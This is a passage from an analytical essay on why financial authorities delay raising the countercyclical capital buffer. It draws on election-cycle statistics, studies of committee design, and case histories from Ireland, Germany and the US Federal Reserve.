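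A neutral rate also helps with the political problem that the theory of delegation describes. Under the original design, an authority had to show that credit was excessive before it could ask for more capital, usually while banks, borrowers and ministers were enjoying the boom. With a neutral rate, it makes the case once, in a calmer period, and the requirement then stays in place unless someone decides to lower it. An authority biased towards inaction therefore leaves the rate at 1% or 2% instead of zero.

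That advantage ends once the rate reaches the neutral level. Suppose an authority thinks a boom calls for a rate of 2.5% and is willing to raise it by half a point a year. It would need five years starting from zero and three starting from a neutral rate of 1%, but it would still have to make those three increases during the boom, against the same objections. The European Central Bank and the ESRB reported in a joint statement (ECB and ESRB, 2025) that authorities with a neutral rate expect it to make banks build up capital earlier, without raising total requirements at the peak of the cycle.

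A neutral rate is therefore weak evidence that an authority will restrain a boom. A bank that must meet a 1% buffer both before and during a boom faces no new restraint when lending accelerates. The policy makes banks safer and spares officials a hard decision, but it doesn't show that they would have made that decision if necessary.

### Rates in 2026

At the start of 2020, just before the pandemic, 13 of the 30 countries in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) had a buffer rate above zero, in force or announced. By 31 March 2026, 25 did, according to the ESRB's *Annual Report 2025*, and 17 had adopted a neutral rate or something close to one. The capital that euro area banks hold for the buffer rose by €82.4bn between the third quarters of 2022 and 2025, but most of their macroprudential buffers are still of kinds that authorities do not expect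 to release.

Authorities have kept raising the buffer, and at least nine European countries announced increases between April 2025 and September 2026. The ESRB describes most of them, and the ECB's *Macroprudential measures* page lists two later ones, in Lithuania in July and Croatia in September. Jyotsna V's *Czech Central Bank Raises Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate* reports the Czech central bank's June decision. The table compares each country's latest rate with the neutral rate that Miettinen and Nier listed for it in January 2025.

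| Country | Latest rate announced | Neutral rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 2.25% | none |
| Croatia | 2.25% | none |
| Belgium | 1.25% | none |
| Cyprus | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Czech Republic | 1.5% | 1% |
| Lithuania | 1.25% | 1% |
| Poland | 2% | 2% |
| Spain | 1% | 1% |
| Greece | 0.5% | 0.5% |

Poland, Spain and Greece were only moving up to their neutral rates, and the Greek authority said that cyclical risks were limited. The other six went further or had no neutral rate to move to. Reuters' *Czech central bank increases countercyclical capital buffer rate as lending strong* reported that the bank acted because of strong lending, rising debt and higher flat prices. Bulgaria's central bank cited rapid credit growth, and Croatia's cited an expanding financial cycle. The designers of the buffer had decisions like these in mind, and authorities took them while lending was still growing.

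Counting buffer increases can overstate how much authorities tightened. Belgium raised its buffer to 1.25%, but at the same time it decided to remove a separate 6% requirement on certain banks' mortgage lending, because it judged that mortgage risks had fallen and wanted a simpler system. Some Belgian banks may therefore need less capital than before, even though the buffer increase counts as tightening.

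Authorities still pay little attention to the credit gap. BTA's *Bulgaria's Central Bank Keeps Countercyclical Capital Buffer Rate for Banks at 2%* reported that the bank decided to keep its rate at 2% for the last quarter of 2026 even though credit was low relative to national income. Denmark's Systemic Risk Council (2025), the expert body that advises the minister, recommended keeping the rate at 2.5%, citing high bank earnings and geopolitical tension as part of the background.

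### Why so many stayed at zero

The simplest explanation for the low rates before 2020 is that most countries had no credit boom. Households and companies in much of Europe were still paying down the debts of the previous decade. Half of the credit gaps in Döme and Sigmund's data are below −16, and they say that other indicators did not point to excessive credit growth between 2015 and 2019 either. An authority that left its rate at zero in those conditions was following the Basel Committee's advice. The lack of credit booms probably explains a large share of the zeros, so a count of 14 countries out of 58 does not by itself show that authorities failed.

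But a very negative gap may also reflect a flaw in the measure. The long-run trend includes the boom before 2008, so it stayed high for years after borrowing fell. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a country's credit has dropped to 130% of national income while the trend is still at 155%, a gap of −25 percentage points. If credit then climbs to 145% in four years, the increase might well worry an authority, but the gap is still about −10 points and the formula still gives a buffer of zero.

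Miettinen and Nier think this mattered, and report that some policymakers felt unable to act while the gap was deeply negative. But it can't have been decisive, because the countries that acted had slightly more negative gaps on average than those that did not. An authority that wanted to tighten could set the formula aside, as the Basel Committee had always allowed. The faulty measure is more likely to have mattered where an authority was already hesitant or had to persuade others, since opponents of an increase could point to the official indicator.

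*The open-endedness of macroprudential policy* (2019), an article in the journal Business and Politics, goes further and argues that no indicator could have shown authorities when to raise the buffer. It draws on policy documents and confidential interviews with senior officials and bankers. The article reasons that because risk in a financial system comes from the beliefs and behaviour of the people in it, measures based on market data look most reassuring in a boom, just when danger is greatest. Measures based on past crises avoid that problem, but they can miss a crisis that starts with a new product or a new kind of lender.

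Under a fixed rule, banks would also know which indicator triggers a higher requirement, which would give them a reason to lend in ways it does not capture. If officials use their judgement instead, an unexpected increase may frighten investors who assume that the authority knows something they do not. According to the article, the rules' designers preferred automatic triggers in principle but could not find any they trusted.

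Officials found systemic risk hard to measure. The ESRB developed "heat maps", meant to warn of danger by colour, then decided not to publish them. An EU policymaker interviewed for the article said many indicators "started to signal green exactly when we were most preoccupied". Another official, asked how to measure systemic risk, replied "Nobody knows". The Bank of England's committee listed 18 core indicators without saying how it would combine them into a decision.

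This is good evidence on why the international rules ended up so vague, but it is less convincing as an explanation for rates of zero. Officials in Stockholm and Madrid faced the same uncertainty, and before the pandemic Sweden had a rate of 2.5% while Spain had none. Uncertainty also doesn't favour zero over any other rate. An authority that cannot tell when a crisis is coming could reasonably require banks to hold some extra capital all the time, which is the reasoning behind the neutral rate. Measuring risk was no easier in 2025 than in 2015, yet many more countries had a buffer.

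Political pressure could explain why uncertainty so often led to inaction. One official interviewed for the article said that supervisors have "a strong incentive to wait and see", because in good times there is always more evidence of safety than of danger. Miettinen and Nier expect the banking lobby and politicians to resist requests for more capital. One official in Eurofi's *Macroprudential framework review* (2026), a record of a discussion among officials and financial firms, said that national economic conditions do not justify all the differences in when and how far countries have raised the buffer.

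None of this shows that a minister or a bank stopped a particular increase. The spread of neutral buffer rates after 2022 fits the political explanation, since authorities built buffers more readily once they no longer had to prove that a boom was under way. But interest rates also rose sharply then and lifted bank profits, which made extra capital cheaper to build and gave banks less reason to object. The pandemic had also just shown authorities what happens when they have no buffer to release. A count of decisions cannot separate these causes, because they all pushed buffer rates up at about the same time.

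## What cross-country statistics say about elections and independence

Researchers can use election dates to separate political pressure from other causes of inaction. Most democracies set these dates years ahead, so they have little to do with how fast banks are lending. If authorities tighten less often just before elections than at other times with similar economic conditions, politics is the most likely reason. Researchers can then test whether the pattern is weaker where officials have more independence.

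Müller ran the best-known test of this kind in a December 2019 working paper, published in a journal in 2023. The paper covers 221 elections in 58 democracies from 2000 to 2014 and focuses on sectoral capital requirements, which make banks hold more capital against particular kinds of loan, usually mortgages or consumer credit. Regulators often raise these requirements by changing a risk weight. If a regulator raises the weight on mortgages from 35% to 50%, a £100m mortgage book counts as £50m of risk-weighted assets instead of £35m, and a bank that must hold 10% capital needs £5m against it instead of £3.5m.

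### Fewer tightenings before elections

Müller took the change in these requirements for each country and quarter from an existing database, which scores changes from −3 to 3, with positive numbers for tightening and zero for no change. He then used a regression to compare the quarter before each election with all other quarters. The regression includes a separate average for each country, so that countries that change their rules often do not distort the result, and one for each quarter, to remove the effect of worldwide events such as the 2008 crisis. The main version also adjusts for 18 measures of the economy and the banks, including credit growth, interest rates and bad loans.

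The score is 0.020 lower in the quarter before an election than at other times if those 18 measures are excluded, and 0.029 lower if they are included. When Müller compared only quarters within the same country and the same year, the difference grew to 0.041. These numbers look small because changes were rare. The average score was 0.011 a quarter, or one net tightening step about every 23 years for a typical country. The pre-election effect is large enough to turn that slow tightening into a slight loosening.

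Müller's smallest estimate of the election effect is 11% of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely the scores are spread. Only about one quarter in sixteen comes just before an election, so in the ordinary statistical sense these quarters account for well under 1% of the variation in policy decisions, and authorities mostly tightened or stood still for other reasons. Müller therefore overstates the result in writing that electoral cycles explain around 11% of the variation, and more than 20% on the largest estimate.

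The dip is small, but the evidence that elections cause it is fairly good. Growth, credit and the condition of the banks did not differ systematically before elections. Governments also tend to run looser policies before elections, which should give regulators more reason to tighten. Müller also ran the regression on 1,000 sets of invented election dates with the same spacing as the real ones, and fewer than 1% produced as strong a result as the real dates.

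A government could still call an early election because the economy is doing well, which would make cause and effect hard to separate. Müller separated elections held on the normal timetable, which were about three-quarters of the total, from the rest. The effect was −0.035 before regular elections and −0.014 before the others, and the second figure was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect was much larger before close elections (−0.053) than before elections with a clear winner (−0.005). Müller lacked polls for many countries and had to judge closeness by the final result, so some of the "close" elections may not have looked close to politicians at the time.

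Booms strengthened the effect. When the ratio of private credit to national income was growing unusually fast (one standard deviation above the average rate), the effect was more than twice its normal size, and the rules were already looser up to three quarters before the vote. Fast economic growth, rising house prices and high bank profits also strengthened it. An authority is supposed to tighten in these conditions, but this is also when a politician might most fear a squeeze on credit. Müller cites work by Antoniades and Calomiris on American presidential elections, which found that voters punish the incumbent for a mortgage credit crunch but do not reward a mortgage boom.

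### What was missing, and who seems to have wanted it

The effect comes from regulators tightening less before elections. Müller found no case of regulators tightening a sectoral capital requirement in the quarter before an election, and no matching rise in loosening. Inaction bias would produce this pattern, which is hard to see in a single country because when a minister persuades a regulator to wait, there is no decision to observe. The pattern also makes general paralysis before elections a poor explanation, since a paralysed authority would loosen less often too.

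An authority that delayed tightening until just after an election would do little harm. Müller looked for such a catch-up in the two quarters after each vote and found no clear sign of one. Policy over the quarters before and after the vote combined was still looser than at other times, but the difference was statistically significant only in his strictest comparison, and then only weakly. He rightly urges caution about this result. Some of the missing tightening may have come a year later, when it would be hard to link to the election.

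The result also depends on very few events. Müller counts 51 changes in sectoral capital requirements over the fifteen years, and Brazil, India, Thailand and Israel made 25 of them. His estimates held up when he dropped the countries that changed their rules most often, and when he dropped each continent in turn, so no single country or region produced them. But even if all 51 changes had been tightenings, only about three would have fallen just before an election by chance, so the finding amounts to about three missing decisions. The probability of none falling then would be roughly one in thirty, which is low but not negligible.

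Müller thinks voters, not banks, were the reason for the missing decisions. The effect was clearest for rules on mortgages and consumer loans, which households notice. There was also a dip for limits on the size of a mortgage relative to the price of the home. He found a much smaller effect for general capital requirements, which banks have at least as much reason to dislike. The effect did not vary with the concentration of the banking industry, the strictness of rules on political donations, the share of banks with a former politician on the board, or whether the central bank's governor had worked in finance. He also tested whether regulators wait because nobody knows what the next government will do, but none of his four measures of uncertainty mattered.

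The evidence on households is stronger than the evidence that bank lobbying has no influence. There are so few changes to study that a modest effect of lobbying could easily go undetected, and Müller says that readers should take his measures of political connections "with a grain of salt". Banks might also lobby just as hard in every quarter, which would hold back tightening all the time without producing an electoral cycle.

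### Where independence helped, and where it did not

Delegation theory predicts that the electoral cycle will disappear where officials are well protected from politicians. The evidence on interest rates fits this prediction. In countries with little central bank independence, policy rates tended to be lower and central bank reserves grew faster before elections, but neither pattern appeared where the central bank was highly independent.

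Müller then looked at capital requirements in countries where the central bank had the main say over them. He left out the euro area because the usual indices of independence describe the European Central Bank, while national authorities make most of these decisions. Capital requirements followed almost the same election cycle whether the central bank was more or less independent. Even on his most favourable estimate, independence would have to rise by nearly three standard deviations to remove the cycle. He drew the same lesson in a ProMarket article about an earlier draft, suggesting that such rules may be "too blunt of a tool" for independent institutions to shield from politics.

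This is evidence against expecting central banks' success against inflation to carry over to credit, but it is limited because the indices mostly measure freedom over monetary policy. A central bank can be free to set interest rates and still need a minister's consent, or at least goodwill, before it tightens the rules on mortgages. When Müller used measures closer to the people who write those rules, independence looked more useful. In countries where a survey classed bank supervisors as politically independent, the election cycle was close to zero, although a difference that large could arise by chance about one time in seven. The cycle was concentrated in countries whose central bank governor had previously worked at the finance ministry. The abstract of the study Müller published in 2023 lists close ties between regulators and politicians as a condition that strengthens the cycle, and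 no longer mentions central bank independence.

Financial stability committees also weakened the cycle if they could carry out policy, not just give advice. Müller's estimate implies that such a committee cancels the cycle completely, but I am wary of that estimate.

Müller classified countries by whether they had such a committee, using data that Edge and Liang collected in 2017. Only 12 of the 58 countries in Edge and Liang's sample had a committee of any kind before the 2008 crisis, so many of the elections between 2000 and 2014 took place before the committee existed. The result may reflect the sort of country that later creates a strong committee more than the effect of the committee itself.

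### What happened when others repeated the test

The countercyclical buffer hardly appears in Müller's data, which end in 2014, when very few authorities had raised it. The closest equivalent in the study is the general capital requirement, for which he found little evidence of an election cycle. That makes some sense, since few voters have heard of the buffer and it adds little to the price of a mortgage. Applying his result to the buffer therefore means extending it to a later period and to a type of rule where the evidence was weak.

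Gáspár, Sandström and colleagues (2025), working with the Institute for Replication, which checks published research, retested Müller's results in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation – A Replication of Müller (2023)*. They reproduced his results in full using his own files. They then measured the policy changes differently, altered the specification of the main regressions, and recalculated the margins of error by bootstrapping (drawing repeated random samples from the data), and the main results held each time. But the results vanished when they used new data to extend the analysis to a later period. They also report suggestive evidence that the original findings rest on rather limited variation in policy, which fits the count of about three missing decisions.

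The original pattern may have been partly luck, which can easily happen with so few events. It may also have been real and then faded, perhaps because the institutions that governments built after 2008 protected regulators better. That would strengthen the case for delegation, but Müller's figures give it little support, since the lack of tightening before elections was somewhat more pronounced from 2007 onwards than in earlier years. The choice of database could also matter, because the three that Müller compared often agreed poorly on policy changes, although an election cycle appeared in all of them. For now, the safest reading is that authorities avoided tightening household credit before elections in the years up to 2014, and that we can't assume they kept doing so.

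Sever and Yücel (2022), in *The effects of elections on macroprudential policy*, studied a larger group of 80 countries from 1990 to 2016. They also found looser policy before elections, especially where institutions were weaker, and no reversal in the year after. But they found that authorities became more likely to loosen policy in the year before an election, while Müller found that authorities failed to tighten it in the last quarter before one. This difference matters when designing an authority, because a rule that makes loosening difficult would address the behaviour Sever and Yücel describe but not a failure to tighten. Sever and Yücel's data also end too early to show much about the buffer.

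### Which bodies used the buffer

Edge and Liang studied the buffer directly. For each year from 2015 to 2019, they asked whether a country had set a rate above zero, and whether that depended on who was in charge. They used cluster analysis to group the 47 financial stability committees by similar features. Of the 13 committees in the relatively strong group, only the British and French ones could set the buffer themselves. The rest could make formal recommendations, or require a regulator to comply or explain why not. The 13 in the weakest group were mostly informal arrangements between agencies, and only one had any of these powers.

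Edge and Liang list the 14 countries that had used the buffer by May 2019. Sorting that list by type of arrangement gives these counts:

| Arrangement | Countries | Used the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest committees | 13 | 7 |
| Committees in between | 21 | 2 |
| Weakest committees | 13 | 2 |
| No committee | 11 | 3 |
| **Who sets the rate** | | |
| Committee, finance ministry or government | 6 | 4 |
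| Central bank | 34 | 6 |
| Separate bank regulator | 15 | 4 |

The raw counts could mislead if, for example, the countries with strong committees also had faster credit growth. Edge and Liang therefore used a logit model, which adds up a country's features, each with its own weight, and converts the total into a probability. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, −2 gives 12%, and −4 gives 2%. The features included credit growth in the previous two years, economic growth, inflation and the cost of the last crisis. The model also gives each country its own term, because a country that used the buffer in one year usually did so in the next. The 270 observations come from only 54 countries, and the evidence about governance comes mainly from comparing those countries with one another.

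With the other features at their averages, the model's estimated probability of using the buffer in a given year is 21% for countries with the strongest committees and 7% for those with the weakest. The claim that strong committees are three times as likely to act comes from this comparison. But the estimate is 17% for countries with no committee and 15% for those with a committee in between. A strong committee therefore looks only slightly better than leaving the job to one agency, nearly always the central bank, while a weak committee looks worse than having none.

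A committee's size mattered at least as much as its strength. A strong committee of two agencies had a 50% probability of using the buffer, compared with 12% for a strong committee of five. Based on size alone, Edge and Liang estimate that committees of four or more agencies, which make up 29 of the 47, are less likely to act than a single authority. They attribute this to the difficulty of coordination. Each agency on a committee also has a chance to ask for more time.

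Edge and Liang report that countries with strong committees respond more to credit growth, which would suggest that these committees act for the right reasons, but their results are weak evidence of any difference in judgement. When credit growth is one standard deviation higher in both years, the probability of using the buffer rises with either kind of committee, from 21% to 50% with a strong one and from 7% to 18% with a weak one. Both probabilities grow by a factor of about two and a half, and the regression has no term that would let credit growth matter more in one group than in the other. The larger rise for strong committees comes mostly from the shape of the logit curve, which is steeper near 50% than near zero.

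The gap is wider when countries are compared by who controls the buffer. The probability was between 45% and 50% where a committee or finance ministry set the rate, or a committee formally advised on it. It was about 13% where a bank regulator set the rate, and 14% where a central bank set it or advised on it. Edge and Liang suggest that a ministry or committee new to the task had to build a process, with regular assessments and someone accountable for the result. An established regulator could treat the buffer as one more item in its existing work, which mainly concerned the safety of individual banks.

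### How far to trust the comparison

Only six countries had given the decision to a committee, ministry or government, and four of them, Britain, Denmark, France and Norway, had used the buffer. If two of those four had waited another year, the raw share using it would have fallen from two-thirds to one-third. The finding about strong committees also depends on a few countries, and it falls just short of conventional statistical significance without Britain and France. The seven users with strong committees include Germany, whose rate was only 0.25%.

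The link between powerful committees and use of the buffer could also arise because governments that suffered badly in 2008 were determined both to create such committees and to see the buffer used. Edge and Liang tried to account for this by controlling for either what each country had spent on rescuing its banks, as a share of national income, or its peak share of bad loans. Countries with costlier crises were more likely to use the buffer, but the differences between institutions remained.

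That control measures the damage a crisis did, which is only part of what makes a government determined. Edge and Liang therefore also modelled the creation of a strong committee and the use of the buffer together. Strong committees still made a difference, but none of the factors used to predict which countries would create one was statistically significant. This method has to separate the reasons for creating a committee from the committee's effects, and it cannot do much if it fails to identify those reasons. When Edge and Liang looked at 2019 alone, which avoids counting the same country several times, the effect of strong committees was weaker and significant only at the 10% level.

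Edge and Liang also tested the extra capital that Basel III requires from the largest and most interconnected banks, and found that strong committees made no difference to the size of this surcharge. If governments that like high capital requirements were simply more likely to set up strong committees, one might expect higher surcharges in those countries too. Their explanation is that regulators set the surcharge once, under detailed international rules, but must reconsider the buffer every few months, which gives a committee more chances to influence it. That seems plausible, although most countries that set a minimum surcharge of at least 1% chose exactly 1%, so there was little variation for a committee to affect.

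Edge and Liang cite an earlier IMF study, published by Lim and colleagues in 2013, which found some evidence that authorities responded faster to an upturn in credit when the central bank had a stronger role. But its sample of 39 countries was weighted towards emerging economies, and it used the arrangements those countries had in 2011, before many of the committees existed.

Events since 2019 also affect the comparison. Most European countries now have a rate above zero, and in most of these a central bank or bank regulator must make the decision, because so few countries had given it to anyone else. The early lead of ministries and committees may therefore mean only that they acted sooner. But many of the later increases were steps towards a neutral rate, so they are not evidence that central banks and regulators have become as willing as ministries and committees to tighten against a boom.

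### Should politicians be kept out?

Müller's results suggest that politicians discourage tightening near an election, while Edge and Liang's suggest that tightening is more common where the finance ministry has a formal role. Both can be true, since a minister might raise the buffer in the second year of a term and refuse any new limit on mortgages in the fourth. The studies also cover different tools and periods that barely overlap. Müller asked when authorities tightened, whereas Edge and Liang asked whether a country had a positive buffer rate at all.

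The election cycle Müller found persisted even where central banks were independent, and central banks that controlled the buffer were no quicker to use it than other bank regulators. Neither study therefore supports the view that an independent central bank solves the problem. Both studies' results favor committees with real powers, but these findings are not fully independent, because Müller took his information about committees from Edge and Liang.

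Even among the strong committees, the finance ministry chairs or co-chairs about half, and the central bank chairs or co-chairs a similar share. Edge and Liang conclude that only the strong or small committees look like functional rather than symbolic delegation. If so, politicians who seriously wanted the tool used often kept a seat on the committee.

The countries that the statistics count as examples of political control may have raised their buffers early because their ministers received public expert advice. In Norway, the central bank sent the finance ministry a recommendation on the buffer and published it. In Denmark, an expert council advised the minister. A minister in that position can refuse to tighten, but only publicly and after the experts' figure is known. There are too few of these countries for a regression to separate the minister's influence from that of the published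 advice, so the results are not good evidence that ministers should decide alone.

Neither study can show whether authorities avoid raising the buffer before an election, or whether that depends on who decides, because Edge and Liang's model has no variable for elections and Müller's data contain almost no decisions on the buffer. Researchers could now answer both questions using the date of each increase since 2015, the time left until the next election, and the body responsible. They would have to treat scheduled moves towards a neutral rate separately, since an authority may have announced those long before the campaign began.

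## Case histories of tightening, delay and refusal

Comparing decisions with election dates can reveal a pattern across many countries, but not why a particular authority held back. A minister may have pressed it not to act, or its members may have concluded from the figures that lending was safe. Speeches, votes and parliamentary papers sometimes help to tell the two apart.

### Ten booms before the buffer

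Governments loosened financial rules during booms long before the countercyclical buffer existed. *Regulatory Cycles: Revisiting the Political Economy of Financial Crises* (Dagher 2018) covers ten booms that ended in a crash. Two were English, the South Sea Bubble of 1720 and the boom of 1822 to 1825, and three were American, in the 1920s, 1990s and 2000s. The others were Japan in the 1980s, Sweden around 1990, South Korea in the 1990s, and Ireland and Spain in the 2000s.

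In almost all of these cases, the boom followed deregulation, usually concentrated in the five years before the crisis. Governments often subsidised borrowing as well, and supervisors became more lenient. Sweden fits the pattern least. It also lifted old restrictions on its banks, but its supervision did not weaken.

The English cases show how a rule can outlast one boom and be repealed during the next. In June 1720 Parliament passed the Bubble Act, which made new joint-stock companies seek its approval. The South Sea Company had lobbied for the act to stop rivals competing for investors' money, so the tightening served the firm at the centre of the boom. Parliament repealed the act in June 1825, a few months before the next panic. Some members sat on the boards of the new companies at the time.

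Dagher started from the economic historians Charles Kindleberger and Robert Aliber's list of the ten biggest financial bubbles. He dropped the Dutch tulip mania, the French Mississippi Bubble and a sovereign debt crisis, treated three booms of the 2000s separately, and added the English crisis of 1825. Every case is therefore a famous disaster. If governments loosened the rules in nine out of ten booms, whether or not they ended in a crash, a list of ten crashes would look much like Dagher's. The study shows that loosening commonly came before these crashes, but not that it made a crash more likely.

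Measuring regulation is also difficult. Dagher relied mostly on historians, who already knew how each episode had ended. Staffing figures offer a partial check. In the United States they support the account, since the number of financial regulators fell for most of the time between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s. But in Ireland the central bank's staffing costs kept rising throughout the boom, even as the government promoted a lighter approach.

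Dagher also explains how regulation could weaken without improper pressure. If voters and politicians share the market's belief that finance has become safer, an honest politician will see less reason for costly rules. Loosening during a boom therefore does not prove that bankers captured the government, although Dagher found plenty of evidence of close ties and corruption.

Most of these booms are weak evidence about independent authorities, because politicians controlled the main decisions. Spain is more useful because its central bank was independent. The bank voiced concern about house prices as early as 2003. It also used dynamic provisioning, which makes banks set money aside in good times for future losses, much as the countercyclical buffer does. These provisions cushioned the early part of the crash but did not prevent a crisis.

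The central bank faced a boom that other parts of the state were feeding. Regional governments controlled both planning permission and many of the savings banks that financed construction. When advisers urged the prime minister in 2004 to reduce tax breaks for home buyers, he refused for political reasons. The central bank was independent and had one good tool, which could make the banks somewhat safer but couldn't stop the construction boom.

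### Ireland's light touch

Between 1996 and 2006, real house prices in Ireland rose by about 190%, compared with 60% in the United States. Bank lending to households grew from 60% of national income in 1997 to about 200% in 2008. By 2006 almost two-thirds of new mortgages were for at least 90% of the home's value, and almost a third were for the full value. These were ordinary mortgages, without the complicated securities that hid risks in America, so supervisors could see what was happening.

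The regulator was new. After a series of tax evasion and fraud scandals, an official inquiry had called for an independent body to take over supervision from the central bank. The government and the central bank resisted, and the compromise, in 2003, was the Irish Financial Services Regulatory Authority, which was part of the central bank but operated independently. It set broad principles and let banks decide how to meet them.

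Dagher cites the report of the official commission that investigated the crisis. Finance ministry officials had worried about tax breaks and the housing market, but the report suggested that the minister was under considerable political pressure not to act. The regulator could also have required bank directors to confirm that their banks were complying with the rules, but it dropped the idea after industry pushback and discussion with the finance ministry.

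This is good evidence of pressure on the minister and some evidence of pressure on the regulator. It does not show that anyone ordered the regulator to leave mortgages alone. Such an order may have been unnecessary, because the government favoured light regulation and the regulator believed in it too. Patrick Honohan, the central bank governor who reported on the failure in 2010, found that the regulatory model assumed well-governed banks would make sound decisions.

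Both explanations therefore apply in Ireland, and they are hard to separate. The government had endorsed the approach that the regulator then followed in good faith. Legal independence would have protected officials who wanted to tighten, but it did not help borrowers or taxpayers when the officials themselves trusted the banks.

### Germany's missing mortgage limits

In Germany, politicians made their choice at an earlier stage, when they decided what powers the regulator should have. In June 2015 the country's financial stability committee, in which the finance ministry, central bank and financial regulator have three votes each, recommended new powers over mortgage lending. The regulator would use them only if a dangerous boom developed. The government agreed, and its bill, the Bundesregierung's *Finanzaufsichtsrechtergänzungsgesetz* (2017), proposed four tools:

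- a cap on borrowing relative to the value of the home;
- a rule on how quickly borrowers must repay;
- a cap on a borrower's debt payments relative to income;
- a cap on a borrower's total debt relative to income.

On 30 March 2017, about six months before a federal election, the Bundestag passed the law without the two income-based caps.

Suppose a household with an income of €60,000 wants to buy a €400,000 flat. If the regulator caps loans at 80% of the home's value, the household can borrow €320,000. If it caps total debt at six times income, the household can borrow €360,000. If a boom then raises the price of the flat to €600,000, the first cap allows €480,000, but the second still allows only €360,000. Unlike a cap based on income, a cap based on property values therefore loosens as prices rise, unless the regulator keeps lowering it.

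The Ausschuss für Finanzstabilität explained in its fourth report to parliament, *Vierter Bericht des Ausschusses für Finanzstabilität zur Finanzstabilität in Deutschland* (2017), that income-based limits were especially suited to making defaults less likely, while a cap on loans relative to property value would mainly reduce the loss after a default.

The Bundestag also added mandatory exemptions for loans below a threshold of at least €50,000, and for larger secured loans that were small enough relative to the property's value. Before using any tool, the regulator would have to consult the banking and property associations and the ministries affected. The finance ministry would have to tell parliament's finance committee as soon as that consultation began. The consultation would give an industry that opposed a limit time to organise against it.

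The governing conservatives' *Finanzausschuss beschließt Schutz vor Überhitzung auf Immobilienmärkten* (CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion, 2017) openly defended the exemptions as a way to let families use low interest rates to buy homes, but gave no reason for dropping the income-based caps. Two months earlier, in *Bundestag berät über Erleichterungen bei Krediten zur Finanzierung von Wohnimmobilien* (2017), the same parliamentary group had complained that young families and older people were struggling to get mortgages after the law changed the previous year.

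There was also a reasonable case that Germany did not need the caps. The committee itself saw little sign of excessive risk. Mortgage lending was growing at 3.8% a year, which was not unusual, and household debt was stable relative to income. But the central bank estimated that homes in German cities were overvalued by 15% to 30%, and the committee wanted the powers in place before a problem arose.

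Voigtländer, in *Macro prudential instruments for the German mortgage market*, urged regulators to assess the effects of earlier reforms before adding more. Germans already sent too much of their savings abroad, Voigtländer argued, and obstacles to investment at home would worsen the imbalance. The *Stellungnahme FinErgG* (2020) of Sparda-Verband, a banking association, praised the law for taking account of German conditions, particularly households' strong capacity to carry debt.

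The record therefore contains both a political motive and an honest disagreement about risk. The approaching election may have made the politicians more cautious, but the documents do not show that it did. As a counterexample, the United Kingdom gave the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee power to limit mortgages relative to borrowers' income in April 2015, a month before a general election.

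German house prices kept rising until 2022, when the regulator announced a countercyclical buffer of 0.75% and an additional capital requirement for residential mortgages. Prices then fell as interest rates rose, but the country did not have a mortgage crisis. The lack of caps seems to have done less harm than their supporters feared, but that doesn't show parliament was right to refuse them, because a country can go for years without needing a safeguard.

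### The American buffer that stayed at zero

The Federal Reserve completed its framework for the countercyclical buffer in September 2016. The board must vote on the rate at least once a year, and may raise it above zero when vulnerabilities in the financial system are "meaningfully above normal". The buffer applies only to the largest banks. The board voted to keep the rate at zero that October (Federal Reserve, 2016) and again in December 2017.

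Lael Brainard, a member of the board, then began to argue for using the buffer. In an April speech, *Safeguarding financial resilience through the cycle*, Brainard (2018) suggested that an increase might become appropriate if pressures continued to build, though she still described the system's overall vulnerabilities as moderate. Eric Rosengren, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, had also recently proposed raising the buffer, according to BloombergQuint's *Fed's Brainard Warns on Softening Rules as Stability Risks Rise*.

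By December Brainard was more worried. In *Assessing Financial Stability over the Cycle* (Brainard, 2018), she concentrated on companies, because households had reduced their debts and banks had more capital than before 2008. Business debt was near a record relative to national income, and the companies adding the most debt already had high debts and low earnings. Leveraged loans, which go to companies that already owe a lot, had grown by 12% in a year to about $1tn. Around 80% of that market lacked some of the usual protections for lenders, up from less than 30% a decade earlier.

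Brainard warned that if earnings fell, heavily indebted companies would cut jobs and investment, and defaults and tighter credit could then reinforce each other. Banks could lose money even on loans they had sold, because they held about $90bn of securities backed by leveraged loans and had increased their lending to other financial firms.

The case for acting then, before any losses appeared, rested partly on cost. Banks were profitable and could meet a modest buffer by keeping capital they already had, or by paying out somewhat less to shareholders. Rebuilding capital in a downturn would be much more expensive. The Federal Reserve could also raise the buffer without raising interest rates enough to end the expansion. And the board could release the buffer for every large bank at once, which it could not do with the capital that banks held because of their annual stress tests.

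Brainard also argued, on political grounds, that markets become overconfident when risks are highest, so an independent regulator should act as a "counterweight". Her argument is close to the theoretical case for delegation, and she made it as someone who had been given the power and wanted to use it.

On 5 March 2019 the Federal Reserve Board voted four to one to keep the buffer rate at zero. Jerome Powell, Richard Clarida, Randal Quarles and Michelle Bowman voted in favour, and Brainard voted against (Federal Reserve, *Board Votes 2019*, 2019). The Federal Reserve (2019) announced the decision the next day, explaining only that the board had followed its framework.

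Quarles, the vice chair for supervision, gave fuller reasons later that month. Quarles (2019), in *Frameworks for the Countercyclical Capital Buffer*, considered four kinds of vulnerability:

| Vulnerability | Quarles's judgement |
|---|---|
| Asset prices | High, though pressure on leveraged loans had eased somewhat |
| Household and business debt | Business debt high, but profits also high; household debt modest |
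| Unstable funding | Low |
| Borrowing by financial firms | Low |

Together, these put the system within its normal range. Quarles also thought banks' direct exposure to risky companies was limited. America's permanent capital requirements were already high, and in the latest stress test the largest banks came through a hypothetical severe recession with more capital than they had held before the 2008 crisis.

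Brainard and Quarles agreed on many of the facts. Both saw high business debt and weaker lending standards, and both thought households and banks were in better shape than a decade earlier. They disagreed on two questions about which reasonable officials could differ: whether a serious problem in one part of the economy was enough to require action when the rest looked sound, and how much reassurance to take from the banks' existing capital.

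However, Quarles acknowledged that the American approach would often leave no buffer to release, which is the main argument for a neutral rate, and he saw advantages in Britain's. A central bank that shared Brainard's fears would have raised the buffer, but even one that shared Quarles's view could have converted some of its permanent requirement into a buffer without making banks hold more capital overall.

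American Banker's *Fed votes against deploying big-bank capital buffer* reported that Powell was willing to use the tool if the test was met, but that other board members feared an increase could itself bring on a downturn. An earlier American Banker article, *Would raising capital requirements for a rainy day hasten one?*, described doubts about whether the Federal Reserve could act without frightening investors. If an authority starts with the buffer at zero, the first increase may look more alarming the longer it waits.

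### Pressure through appointments

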